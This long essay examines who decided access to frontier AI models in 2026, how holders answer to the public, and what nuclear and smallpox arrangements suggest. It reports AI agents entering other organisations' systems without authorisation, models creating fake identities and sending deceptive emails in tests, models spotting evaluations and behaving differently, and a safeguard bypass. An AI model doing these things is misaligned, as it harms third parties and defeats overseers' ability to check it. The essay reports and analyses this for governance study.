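In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Neither company intended this, and both employ AI safety specialists and have strong commercial reasons to avoid such incidents. The failures are therefore evidence about the companies' competence rather than their motives, and they show that a well-meaning holder can be unaware of what its systems are doing.

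Like the false alarm of 1979, the incidents came out of tests and training, which are supposed to make dangerous systems safer. They weaken any argument for a few holders that relies on the few being careful, but not the argument from the number of holders, because nothing suggests that additional holders would have controlled their agents better. Less experienced developers might do worse, or might never discover that anything had happened.

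The incidents also do not provide an estimate of *p*, because the damage was far below catastrophic and nobody knows how many similar failures went unreported. They do show that outsiders need a way to check a holder's conduct without relying on its good intentions or its own account of events.

### Power without abuse

Even a holder that has never misused its power can dominate people in Pettit's sense. Rost argues that the leading AI companies already dominate people this way, because those affected by a decision to release a model have no practical way to challenge it. Outside observers thought Anthropic weakened its safety policy when it revised it in May 2025, but nobody outside the company had the authority to object or demand reasons.

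Under the institutions of the time, no outside authority controlled such decisions. Whether this amounts to domination depends on how much harm a release can do and on whether one accepts Pettit's view of freedom. Someone who thinks that only actual interference makes people less free would say that a careful company has wronged nobody. Others would object that almost everyone has some power to harm a neighbour. Pettit answers that power dominates only when it is uncontrolled. A neighbour who owns a car could run someone over, but he would face the police and the courts.

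This makes the argument less favourable to wide distribution than it first appears. A person at the mercy of ten holders is no freer than a person at the mercy of one, unless the ten restrain one another or something else restrains them all. If a thousand strangers can each make a dangerous virus and nobody can trace them, a person has a thousand potential masters. Having more holders helps only if it makes control over them more effective.

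The specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study considered AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but considered developers, governments and regulators the most responsible for addressing them. Medicine and aviation also separate vulnerability from responsibility, but their enforceable standards and liability give the responsible parties a reason to protect everyone else. Saeri and colleagues think such mechanisms are new or missing for AI.

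### Whether checks on power weaken together

Powerful institutions usually face several separate checks. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but a legislature can still question the bank's governor and eventually replace him. Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability would weaken such checks all at once. If a superintelligent AI governed people, they could not follow its reasons, judge its answers or tell whether it was misusing its authority. Legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination would fail together, because each requires people who can evaluate the ruler independently. People could not judge the AI by its results either, because it might understand the measures of success better than its overseers and be able to shape them.

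This is a philosophical argument about a system that does not exist. One could object that the argument is circular, since its standards come from theories of democracy that assume rulers and citizens can understand each other. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they do not condemn everything. That is a fair reply, but people run those institutions, so the results don't show that the standards are right for a very different kind of ruler.

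Rost's ratings of existing arrangements are the closest thing to a test of the theory. American regulation of AI in medical devices was strained in only one of six respects, while the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies were strained or failing in all six. The companies' models are far more capable, which fits the theory. But medical regulators can order a recall, while nobody can compel a company to keep a voluntary promise, and that would explain the difference just as well. The other four arrangements, ordered from the smallest gap in ability to the largest, have 3, 1, 3 and 4 strained or failing ratings. Rost accepts that this is not a pattern and that six cases cannot separate the effect of capability from that of weak institutions.

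One part of the argument has firmer evidence. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected with nearly 80 percent accuracy that they were being tested, and reports that such models change their behaviour when they do. An inspector may therefore get a misleading result even with full access to a model. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because uranium behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. But some controls don't require understanding the model. A regulator with the legal power to shut down a data centre, for example, can do so without knowing how the model inside works, although it may not know when it should.

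Rost's argument is about an AI that rules people, so applying it to human holders takes a further step. A president or chief executive who uses superintelligent AI still has motives that other people can understand. But courts, legislators and journalists might be unable to work out what that person was doing with the AI, or to predict its effects, unless they had AI of similar quality.

A developer could give a court or a legislature's inspectors structured access to its best models without releasing them publicly. This would add few opportunities for misuse and would also weaken the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. But if the inspectors' only model came from the developer under investigation, they would be using it to look for its maker's misconduct, and a hidden loyalty to its maker would defeat the purpose. They would need at least one comparable model from an independent developer.

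## Who decided on access to frontier models in 2026, and to whom they answered

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government decided who could use some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic chose the first outside users of Claude Mythos Preview, and two months later the government began telling AI companies who could use their newest models. Both said they were preventing cyberattacks and espionage. Most of the people whose security was at stake had no say in the decisions, and the government kept many of its rules secret.

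### How control passed from the company to the government

In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, searched their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. That day the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many of the new partners ran power, water or healthcare systems, or maintained software that others depended on.

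President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in 2026. He told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other *trusted partners*, the organisations that get it before the public. Officials help choose those partners. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order creates no power to require a licence.

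On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its model Mythos 5 with safeguards against hacking. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbade the company to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for every customer.

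Lutnick relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June he let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them, and cooperate with the government.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Later that month, CNBC's sources said both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

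In early August the leading companies agreed to the review framework that Trump had ordered in June. The administration was still keeping it secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share a model with foreign governments.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord also does not specify who may use a restricted model.

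### The same questions for both holders

The table uses six questions to compare Anthropic's choice of partners, the June export controls, and the government's pre-release review of models.

| Question | Anthropic's partner list | June export controls | Government review before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ownership and contract | A 2018 export-control law, though lawyers doubt that it applies | An executive order with no statute behind it |
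| Published criteria | A general one: the harm that an attack on the partner's software could do | None | None: the threshold and framework are secret |
| Reasons given | Published for the programme as a whole | A risk named in a private letter | None required |
| Participation of those affected | Partners, the security industry, maintainers of free software and the US government | Anthropic, mainly after the order | Large developers |
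| Appeal | None announced | Very limited | No enforceable right |
| Outside review | Of the model's safeguards, not of the list | Questions from members of Congress | None in public |

Anthropic needed no special authority to restrict access to Mythos Preview, because companies can generally choose their customers. But a right to withhold a product is much narrower than a right to decide whose hospitals should get protection first.

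Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials regularly use this law to privately tell a company it needs a licence, usually to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls an order covering every foreign national in the world unprecedented. Export-control experts told Reuters that the law might not apply, since customers use the models remotely and the company exports nothing (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the administration had cancelled the rule that would have created an export category for model parameters.

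The review of models before release has a different legal problem. The order describes the review as voluntary, and the government needs no statute to make a voluntary request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a progressive think tank that opposes the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the system "de facto licensing". The best evidence for their view is that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change to the company's launch plan as "bad news", so the company presumably would not have chosen it.

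Anthropic explained its choices better than the government did. It looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But far more organisations meet that description than Anthropic chose, which leaves room for favouritism. The company expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and its 200 partners would be at most one in a thousand of them.

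The government named a risk but gave the public no evidence for it. Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that officials had described a way around Fable's safeguards, but only verbally. The company tested what it believed was the same method and found that it exposed minor flaws that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, but four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all by the same standard.

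They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the ban lifted and who would decide. When Lutnick lifted the ban, he said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not use that statement to predict whether its model would pass.

A company that disagreed with a government decision had few ways to challenge it. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company can bring only narrower claims, such as that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute. Trump's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. An organisation refused access is worse off than the developer, because it may never learn whether the developer or an official refused it.

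### The case for speed and secrecy

Anthropic's best defence is that somebody had to decide quickly and it was the first to know. In June it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Publishing the model would have given attackers immediate access to it, and waiting for a law would have used up most of the time available for repairs. The partners' repairs also help people who never use the model. If the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no partner.

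The government has a stronger claim than a company to make security decisions for Americans, because American voters can replace it. It may also have intelligence that a company lacks. In June officials believed that a model already available to the public had a faulty safeguard, and a slow, public inquiry would have shown attackers where to look. The Commerce Department's spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the episode by pointing out that officials had dealt with their concerns in two weeks.

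Secrecy is useful in testing, too. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them so that it stays below the threshold. Publishing the questions would also show foreign governments which attacks worry the NSA most.

These defences justify only part of what the two holders did. An emergency can justify shutting off a model on a Friday evening without a published rule, but by October the administration had kept a finished framework private for more than two months. Keeping test questions secret doesn't require hiding who decides, what kinds of danger count, or how long a review may last. Even developers can't rely on the framework as a guide. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the August briefing, who said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security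 risk", the two terms that reportedly determine which models the framework covers. A mix of officials runs the review instead of one agency, which makes it harder to know whom to blame for a bad decision.

Secret rules also make abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Outsiders could not tell whether that dispute influenced the June letter.

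Secrecy also hides gaps in the framework, which appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most concern Washington. The omission may be justified, since a government has little chance of reviewing a Chinese model before release, but outsiders cannot judge whether it is.

### Choosing for other countries

Neither defence gives a holder authority over people abroad, who can't vote out an American president or sit on Anthropic's board. The June letter restricted access by nationality. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic could have lost access to a model she had helped to build, while an American with no need for it could have kept using it. The company shut the model off for everyone.

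Refusing to sell someone a product does not usually amount to ruling them. That is harder to say of models that can be used to attack the people who go without, because the holder then decides who will be able to defend themselves in time. Semafor reports that American officials worried that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. They may have been right, but no court or international body could hear the company's side. Anthropic and the American government can claim output legitimacy abroad if their choices make foreigners safer, but they have little claim to input legitimacy there.

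### Nuclear launch and the speed of legislatures

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons gave American presidents a power that the framers of the Constitution meant to deny them. Only Congress may declare war, and its members must hear the case, debate it and vote. Each step gives somebody a chance to expose a bad reason for war. The population provides another check, since a conventional war requires many soldiers, who can refuse to fight. Scarry reads the right to bear arms partly as a way to spread military power among the people. A president can order a nuclear strike without a vote in Congress or the cooperation of a large army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that AI will also remove the check that soldiers place on the use of ordinary force.

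People who defend the president's sole authority usually argue that a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, before Congress could even meet. This is a serious argument for letting one person answer an attack, but a much weaker one for letting one person start a nuclear war. Ted Lieu, one of the four House members who questioned the June letter, has for years sponsored a bill that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war, but Congress has never passed it.

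Scarry concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy and must be eliminated. Congress has paid for the arsenal for some eighty years, which could be seen as consent. But voting to buy a weapon is different from voting to use it against a particular country, and members who approved the money may have hoped that nobody would ever use the weapons.

Decisions about access to AI are rarely as urgent as those about a nuclear launch. The executive order allows 30 days for a review, and Lutnick's ban lasted 18 days. Congress could decide in advance who may suspend a model, on what grounds and for how long. For example, it could let officials suspend a model for 14 days on their own authority, then require them to show a judge their evidence, in private if necessary. Under that rule, officials could have acted just as fast on 12 June, but would have had to justify the ban by 26 June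 or end it. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar power, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

### What cleared committees can do

Legislatures usually oversee secret programmes by letting a few members see the secrets. This approach had a notable success with American nuclear weapons. From 1946, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a legal right to full and current information about the nuclear programme. Some of its members toured bases in Europe in 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft with little to prevent unauthorised use. They pressed for better controls, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons stationed there. The committee could do this because it had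 a right to information, visited the sites and brought an expert from Los Alamos. It also promoted nuclear power enthusiastically. Critics thought it too close to the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

Intelligence committees have often had fewer means of oversight. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of a handful of members who knew about a secret warrantless wiretapping programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he could not evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. In 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, and Wyden knew this was false but could not lawfully say so. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

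British legislators have a similar difficulty. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference in October 2019, two months before a general election. It could not publish the report without his clearance, and voters did not see it until July 2020.

A committee overseeing access to AI would therefore need, in addition to clearances, the list of partners, the test results, and staff or outside experts who could tell whether a claimed danger was real. It would also need some way to warn the public when officials objected. The four House members offered to hold a classified meeting on the June letter, so secrecy alone did not justify leaving Congress without an answer.

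Even a well-equipped committee would have little electoral reason to help a Brazilian hospital that officials had treated unfairly.

### Evaluators, auditors, boards and assemblies

Companies and governments have suggested several other ways to check the holders. These methods differ mainly in who appoints the checker and what happens when it finds a problem.

| Body | What it can see | What it can stop | Who appoints it |
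|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models and their use inside the company, as far as it allows | Nothing directly | An outside organisation, if the company lets its staff in |
| External auditors | Controls, records and test results | Nothing directly, though a regulator may be able to act on their findings | Usually the company |
| Committee of the board | Almost anything in the company | A release or training run, if it has that power and the board supports it | The board |
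| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mainly what the company tells it | Nothing directly, but it can change the board | The existing trustees |
| Cleared legislative committee | Secret evidence, if officials provide it | Funding or legal powers, with the rest of the legislature | Elected politicians |
| Citizens' assembly | What organisers and witnesses present | Nothing, unless a government has promised to act | A lottery |

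Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and can see how it uses models that the public doesn't know about. This access matters because several of the hacking incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests. Evaluators are most useful if they can publish what they find. Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so evaluators also need somebody to check their work. Earlier agreements let the US government test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but did not require it to tell the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

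Under the White House accord, each company hires an external auditor. The companies later agreed to do so by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the accord's text as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That assessment does not cover whether the intentions were good, so an auditor could confirm that only approved partners had used a model without asking whether the company had approved the right ones.

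An auditor that the company can dismiss also has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

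State laws are starting to fill the gap. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Under a law like Illinois's, a developer can no longer skip the audit because it has changed its mind. But requiring an audit doesn't by itself give the auditor power to block a release, and a safety audit doesn't show whether the government chose its trusted partners fairly.

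A company's board has the legal power to stop a release, but it may have too little support to use that power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days, while most of the directors left.

Anthropic has tried to protect its board from investors with a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can still change this arrangement without the trustees' agreement. The trustees may well be more careful than investors would be, but they choose their own successors, and nobody outside the company elected them.

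Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people time to learn from experts. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen by lot spent five weekends on abortion law in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a much more liberal law. The government held a referendum in 2018, which passed with 66 percent of the vote. The process took eighteen months from first meeting to vote. That would be too slow for deciding whether to release one AI model, but fast enough to set the terms for a series of releases, such as how much risk is acceptable or whether hospitals should get access before banks. Dahl argued that experts have no special authority on questions like these.

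An assembly could also include people from other countries, which no national legislature does. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss climate change. Even if everyone chosen takes part, a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 would not show which side most people favoured. An assembly's members would also depend on the organisers for information and could not discuss secret evidence without clearances. Their recommendations would bind a holder only if somebody with power had agreed to follow them.

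### What the polls measure

In polls, large majorities say they want AI regulated, but this does not show that the public has agreed to let a particular company or government hold the technology.

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. But 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Since 58 and 62 add up to 120, at least 20 percent of the public must want more regulation while doubting the government's ability to regulate effectively. A president who cited the 58 percent as support for a secret review would therefore be including people who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI.

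In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities. Eighty percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules. This is better evidence than answers to a question about regulation alone, because Gallup mentioned that AI might develop more slowly. But Gallup didn't specify who would write the rules, and people who want rules for data security may not want the NSA to decide which models they can use.

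The 64 percent figure in the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults combines people who think superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable with people who think nobody should ever develop it. Only the first group might one day accept a careful holder of the technology.

Foreign opinion matters most to the legitimacy of an American holder. In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 37 percent trusted the United States, compared with 53 percent for the European Union and 27 percent for China. All these surveys came before the events of 2026, so opinions may have changed, and they measure only perceived legitimacy. Even a much higher figure would not amount to consent, because respondents could not refuse the arrangement or withdraw their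 approval later.

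## What could lead excluded states to accept control by a few

People abroad cannot vote a holder out of office, but their governments can bargain with it. In the case of nuclear weapons, nearly every government gave up the right to build them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Governments also agreed to leave the last known stocks of smallpox virus in two laboratories, and they have resented that arrangement far less. Comparing the two helps show what excluded countries might accept for AI.

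### The terms of the nuclear bargain

All members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty except the five nuclear-weapon states give up the bomb, and Article III requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their nuclear material. An inspector at a Japanese reactor counts the fuel, checks the seals and cameras from an earlier visit, and compares the results with the operator's records. The five have volunteered some of their civilian sites for inspection, but nobody inspects their warheads on behalf of the other members.

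Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Only about 30 countries run nuclear power plants. For most of the others, the benefits include radiotherapy machines and help with crop research, much of it paid for by an International Atomic Energy Agency fund of about €100 million a year.

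This right is hard to separate from the ability to make a bomb. Power reactors usually need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. But the early stages of enrichment take the most work, so a country that has enriched uranium to 4 percent has already done about two-thirds of the work of reaching 90 percent. Suppliers therefore refuse to sell enrichment plants to many countries, and some of those countries complain that they are not getting what Article IV promised.

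Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and provides for no inspections, so a nuclear state can build a new missile and say it is still willing to negotiate. By contrast, inspectors can check whether a non-nuclear state is breaking the rules by hiding plutonium.

### Near-universal membership and a long complaint

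The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That number includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined. India still got most of the benefits of Article IV while keeping its nuclear weapons, because in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections.

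The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members could have renewed it for a fixed period and made the next renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. Instead they extended it indefinitely, in return for a list of disarmament aims, stronger reviews every five years, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which still does not exist. A member can still withdraw on three months' notice, but threatening to do so gives it little leverage because its withdrawal might prompt its neighbours to arm.

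The holders have partly kept their promise. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Most of the cuts came from bargains between Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals has expired. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must both hold and conclude disarmament negotiations. The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, later sued Britain for failing to do this. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss the case because no legal dispute had existed when it began, so the court never decided whether Britain had kept its promise.

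The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the final draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, but other treaty members could still see that accepting inspectors had not protected those sites from two nuclear-armed states.

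Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the dispute over Iran the primary cause of the failure, but adds that something else might have caused it anyway. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states had already worked together to remove specific disarmament steps from the draft. According to the United Nations, the deleted or weakened passages included one on not using nuclear weapons first and one on the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep the weapons indefinitely.

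The final draft contained one modest gain for the excluded states. At the next conference, in 2031, members would have discussed the nuclear-weapon states' own reports with them in person. The United States proposed to save the section on reviews by adopting it as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked this.

Dissatisfied governments had meanwhile written their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* lists what the treaty bans for every member, including possessing nuclear weapons and threatening to use them. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that the treaty has 75 parties and that all nine nuclear-armed countries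 boycotted its first review conference, which closed on 4 December.

That conference agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund. It also called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control, a subject dropped from the Non-Proliferation Treaty draft in May. Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the ban, credits the conference with influencing a British inquiry into test veterans and a more generous French compensation law. Both came within days of the meeting, but she has an interest in making that claim. The ban has given excluded states a forum and a way to help victims, but it has not removed any warheads.

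Kimball (2026) judges in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that members still voice strong support for the older treaty but have followed through weakly. They probably stay because much of what they gain comes from one another. If Argentina can see that Brazil has no bomb, it has less reason to want one, whatever the United States does. More than 30 members also rely on American protection, and many never wanted the weapons. Near-universal membership is therefore good evidence that countries will give up a weapon if their neighbours do too, but poor evidence that they think the five have a right to keep theirs.

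### Smallpox in two laboratories

Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the vaccination campaign that ended it, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In the mid-1970s, more than 70 laboratories held the virus. WHO asked them to destroy their samples or send them to a few secure sites. The request became more persuasive in 1978, when Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox after an outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England. By 1984, only two laboratories were known to have the virus. One is in Atlanta, and the other was in Moscow until Russia moved its stock to Siberia in 1994.

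The American and Russian governments run the two laboratories that hold live smallpox virus, but their scientists need WHO's permission to work with it. A WHO committee with members from every region considers whether each proposed experiment, such as a drug test, is essential to public health and requires live virus. WHO sends teams to inspect both laboratories, usually every two years. Other laboratories may hold no more than 20 percent of the virus's DNA. The committee's reports go to the World Health Assembly, where each member state has one vote.

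In 1996 the World Health Assembly decided that the two laboratories holding official stocks of smallpox virus should destroy them on 30 June 1999. Before then, the United States changed its mind. American officials feared that another country had secretly kept the virus, and they wanted better drugs and vaccines in case someone released it. The Assembly postponed destruction until 2002, then dropped the deadline while research continued. In 2011 the United States and Russia asked for another five years before the next discussion, and the Assembly gave them three. In 2014 its members again could not agree on a date for destruction, and both laboratories still have the virus.

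Research on the stocks helped to produce the drug tecovirimat, which American regulators approved in 2018. Supporters of destruction reply that scientists already know the virus's full genetic sequence and that another accident could start an epidemic. But destruction would achieve less now than it once would have. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had built horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000 from DNA they had ordered by post.

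Resistance has been milder than in the nuclear case partly because a country without smallpox virus is not at the mercy of a country that has it. The disease could easily spread back to the country that used it, and nobody gains prestige or electricity from owning a sample. The excluded countries also received the main benefit, a world without smallpox, before the debate about the remaining stocks began. And both holders accept a review of their research by a body that answers to everyone else, which no nuclear-weapon state does. Since all of these differences make resistance milder, it is impossible to say how much of the goodwill comes from WHO's supervision.

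WHO supervision also had a serious gap, because it covered only the laboratory that Moscow had declared. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who emigrated in 1992, the Soviet Union was secretly making smallpox for use as a weapon while it hosted one of the two official stocks. Holders also do not always know what they have. In 2014, American government staff found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room in Maryland, and two of them contained live virus.

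Frontier AI is more like nuclear energy than smallpox, because other countries want to use it every day and its peaceful and dangerous uses require the same skills. The smallpox rules could still work for a narrow class of activity. For example, developers might need an international committee's approval for any test in which they switch off a model's safeguards and let it attack software. Few customers would lose anything, and the people whom an escaped agent could harm would gain some say over the test.

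### Getting by without a frontier model

The June export-control letter showed other governments how quickly Washington could cut off their access. The Economist expects both the United States and China to restrict their models for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, asked whether a country's factories would still run if it lost access.

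Buying access is still the easiest way to get the best models, though the supplier's government can cut that access off. The Economist suggests that large customers may have some protection, because developers need their money and would lobby against a ban.

Building a rival is much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. If 20 countries pooled $5 billion each, they would have less than either company has raised, and they would have to agree on who ran the project and where to put it. In 2025 the European Union announced a plan for a €20 billion fund to help build up to five very large computing centres. The Economist considers a state-backed attempt to catch up with the American frontier doomed, and recalls Quaero, a now largely forgotten search engine that France and Germany announced in 2005 as a rival to Google.

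Local data centres are more realistic. If a foreign company withdraws its service, a country that has them can run an open-weight model instead, though its capabilities will be a few months behind. But connecting a data centre to the electricity grid takes about three years in India and Britain, compared with two in the United States, so a government that starts building after its access is cut off will be too late.

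Beijing presents Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American control. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping warned of "new historical injustices" if access stayed unequal, and proposed an open-source community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Yet Business Standard describes reports that China's commerce ministry was discussing export bans on the country's best models, which could stop foreign users from getting the next model.

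South Korea could withhold the memory that AI chips need in return, just as Taiwan could withhold its chips and the Netherlands its chipmaking machines. Most countries have no such leverage and rely on their laws, which seldom apply to the companies that build the models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions it covers legally requires a developer to evaluate its model. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose view the paper discusses, thinks such countries would achieve more by regulating how people use AI.

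Even a close American ally may not hear about a danger in time. An OpenAI agent entered the website of Australia's public health insurance system in June 2026. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Görgen complains more broadly that governments of the global South were absent when American companies and officials decided who would police AI.

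### Promises that a holder cannot easily break

Some proposals would give excluded countries money or guaranteed access if they agreed not to develop dangerous AI themselves. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a review of 47 proposals for international AI institutions that covers seven functions, including distributing benefits and access.

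Whether a government accepts control by a few depends on how far it trusts the holder's promise of access. Suppose a country values that access at 100 and its own programme at 70. If it thinks the holder has a 60 percent chance of keeping its word, the promise is worth only 60, so the country continues its programme. At 80 percent, it would stop. The holder could also raise the promise's value from 60 to 80 by offering a third more access, but becoming more reliable may be easier.

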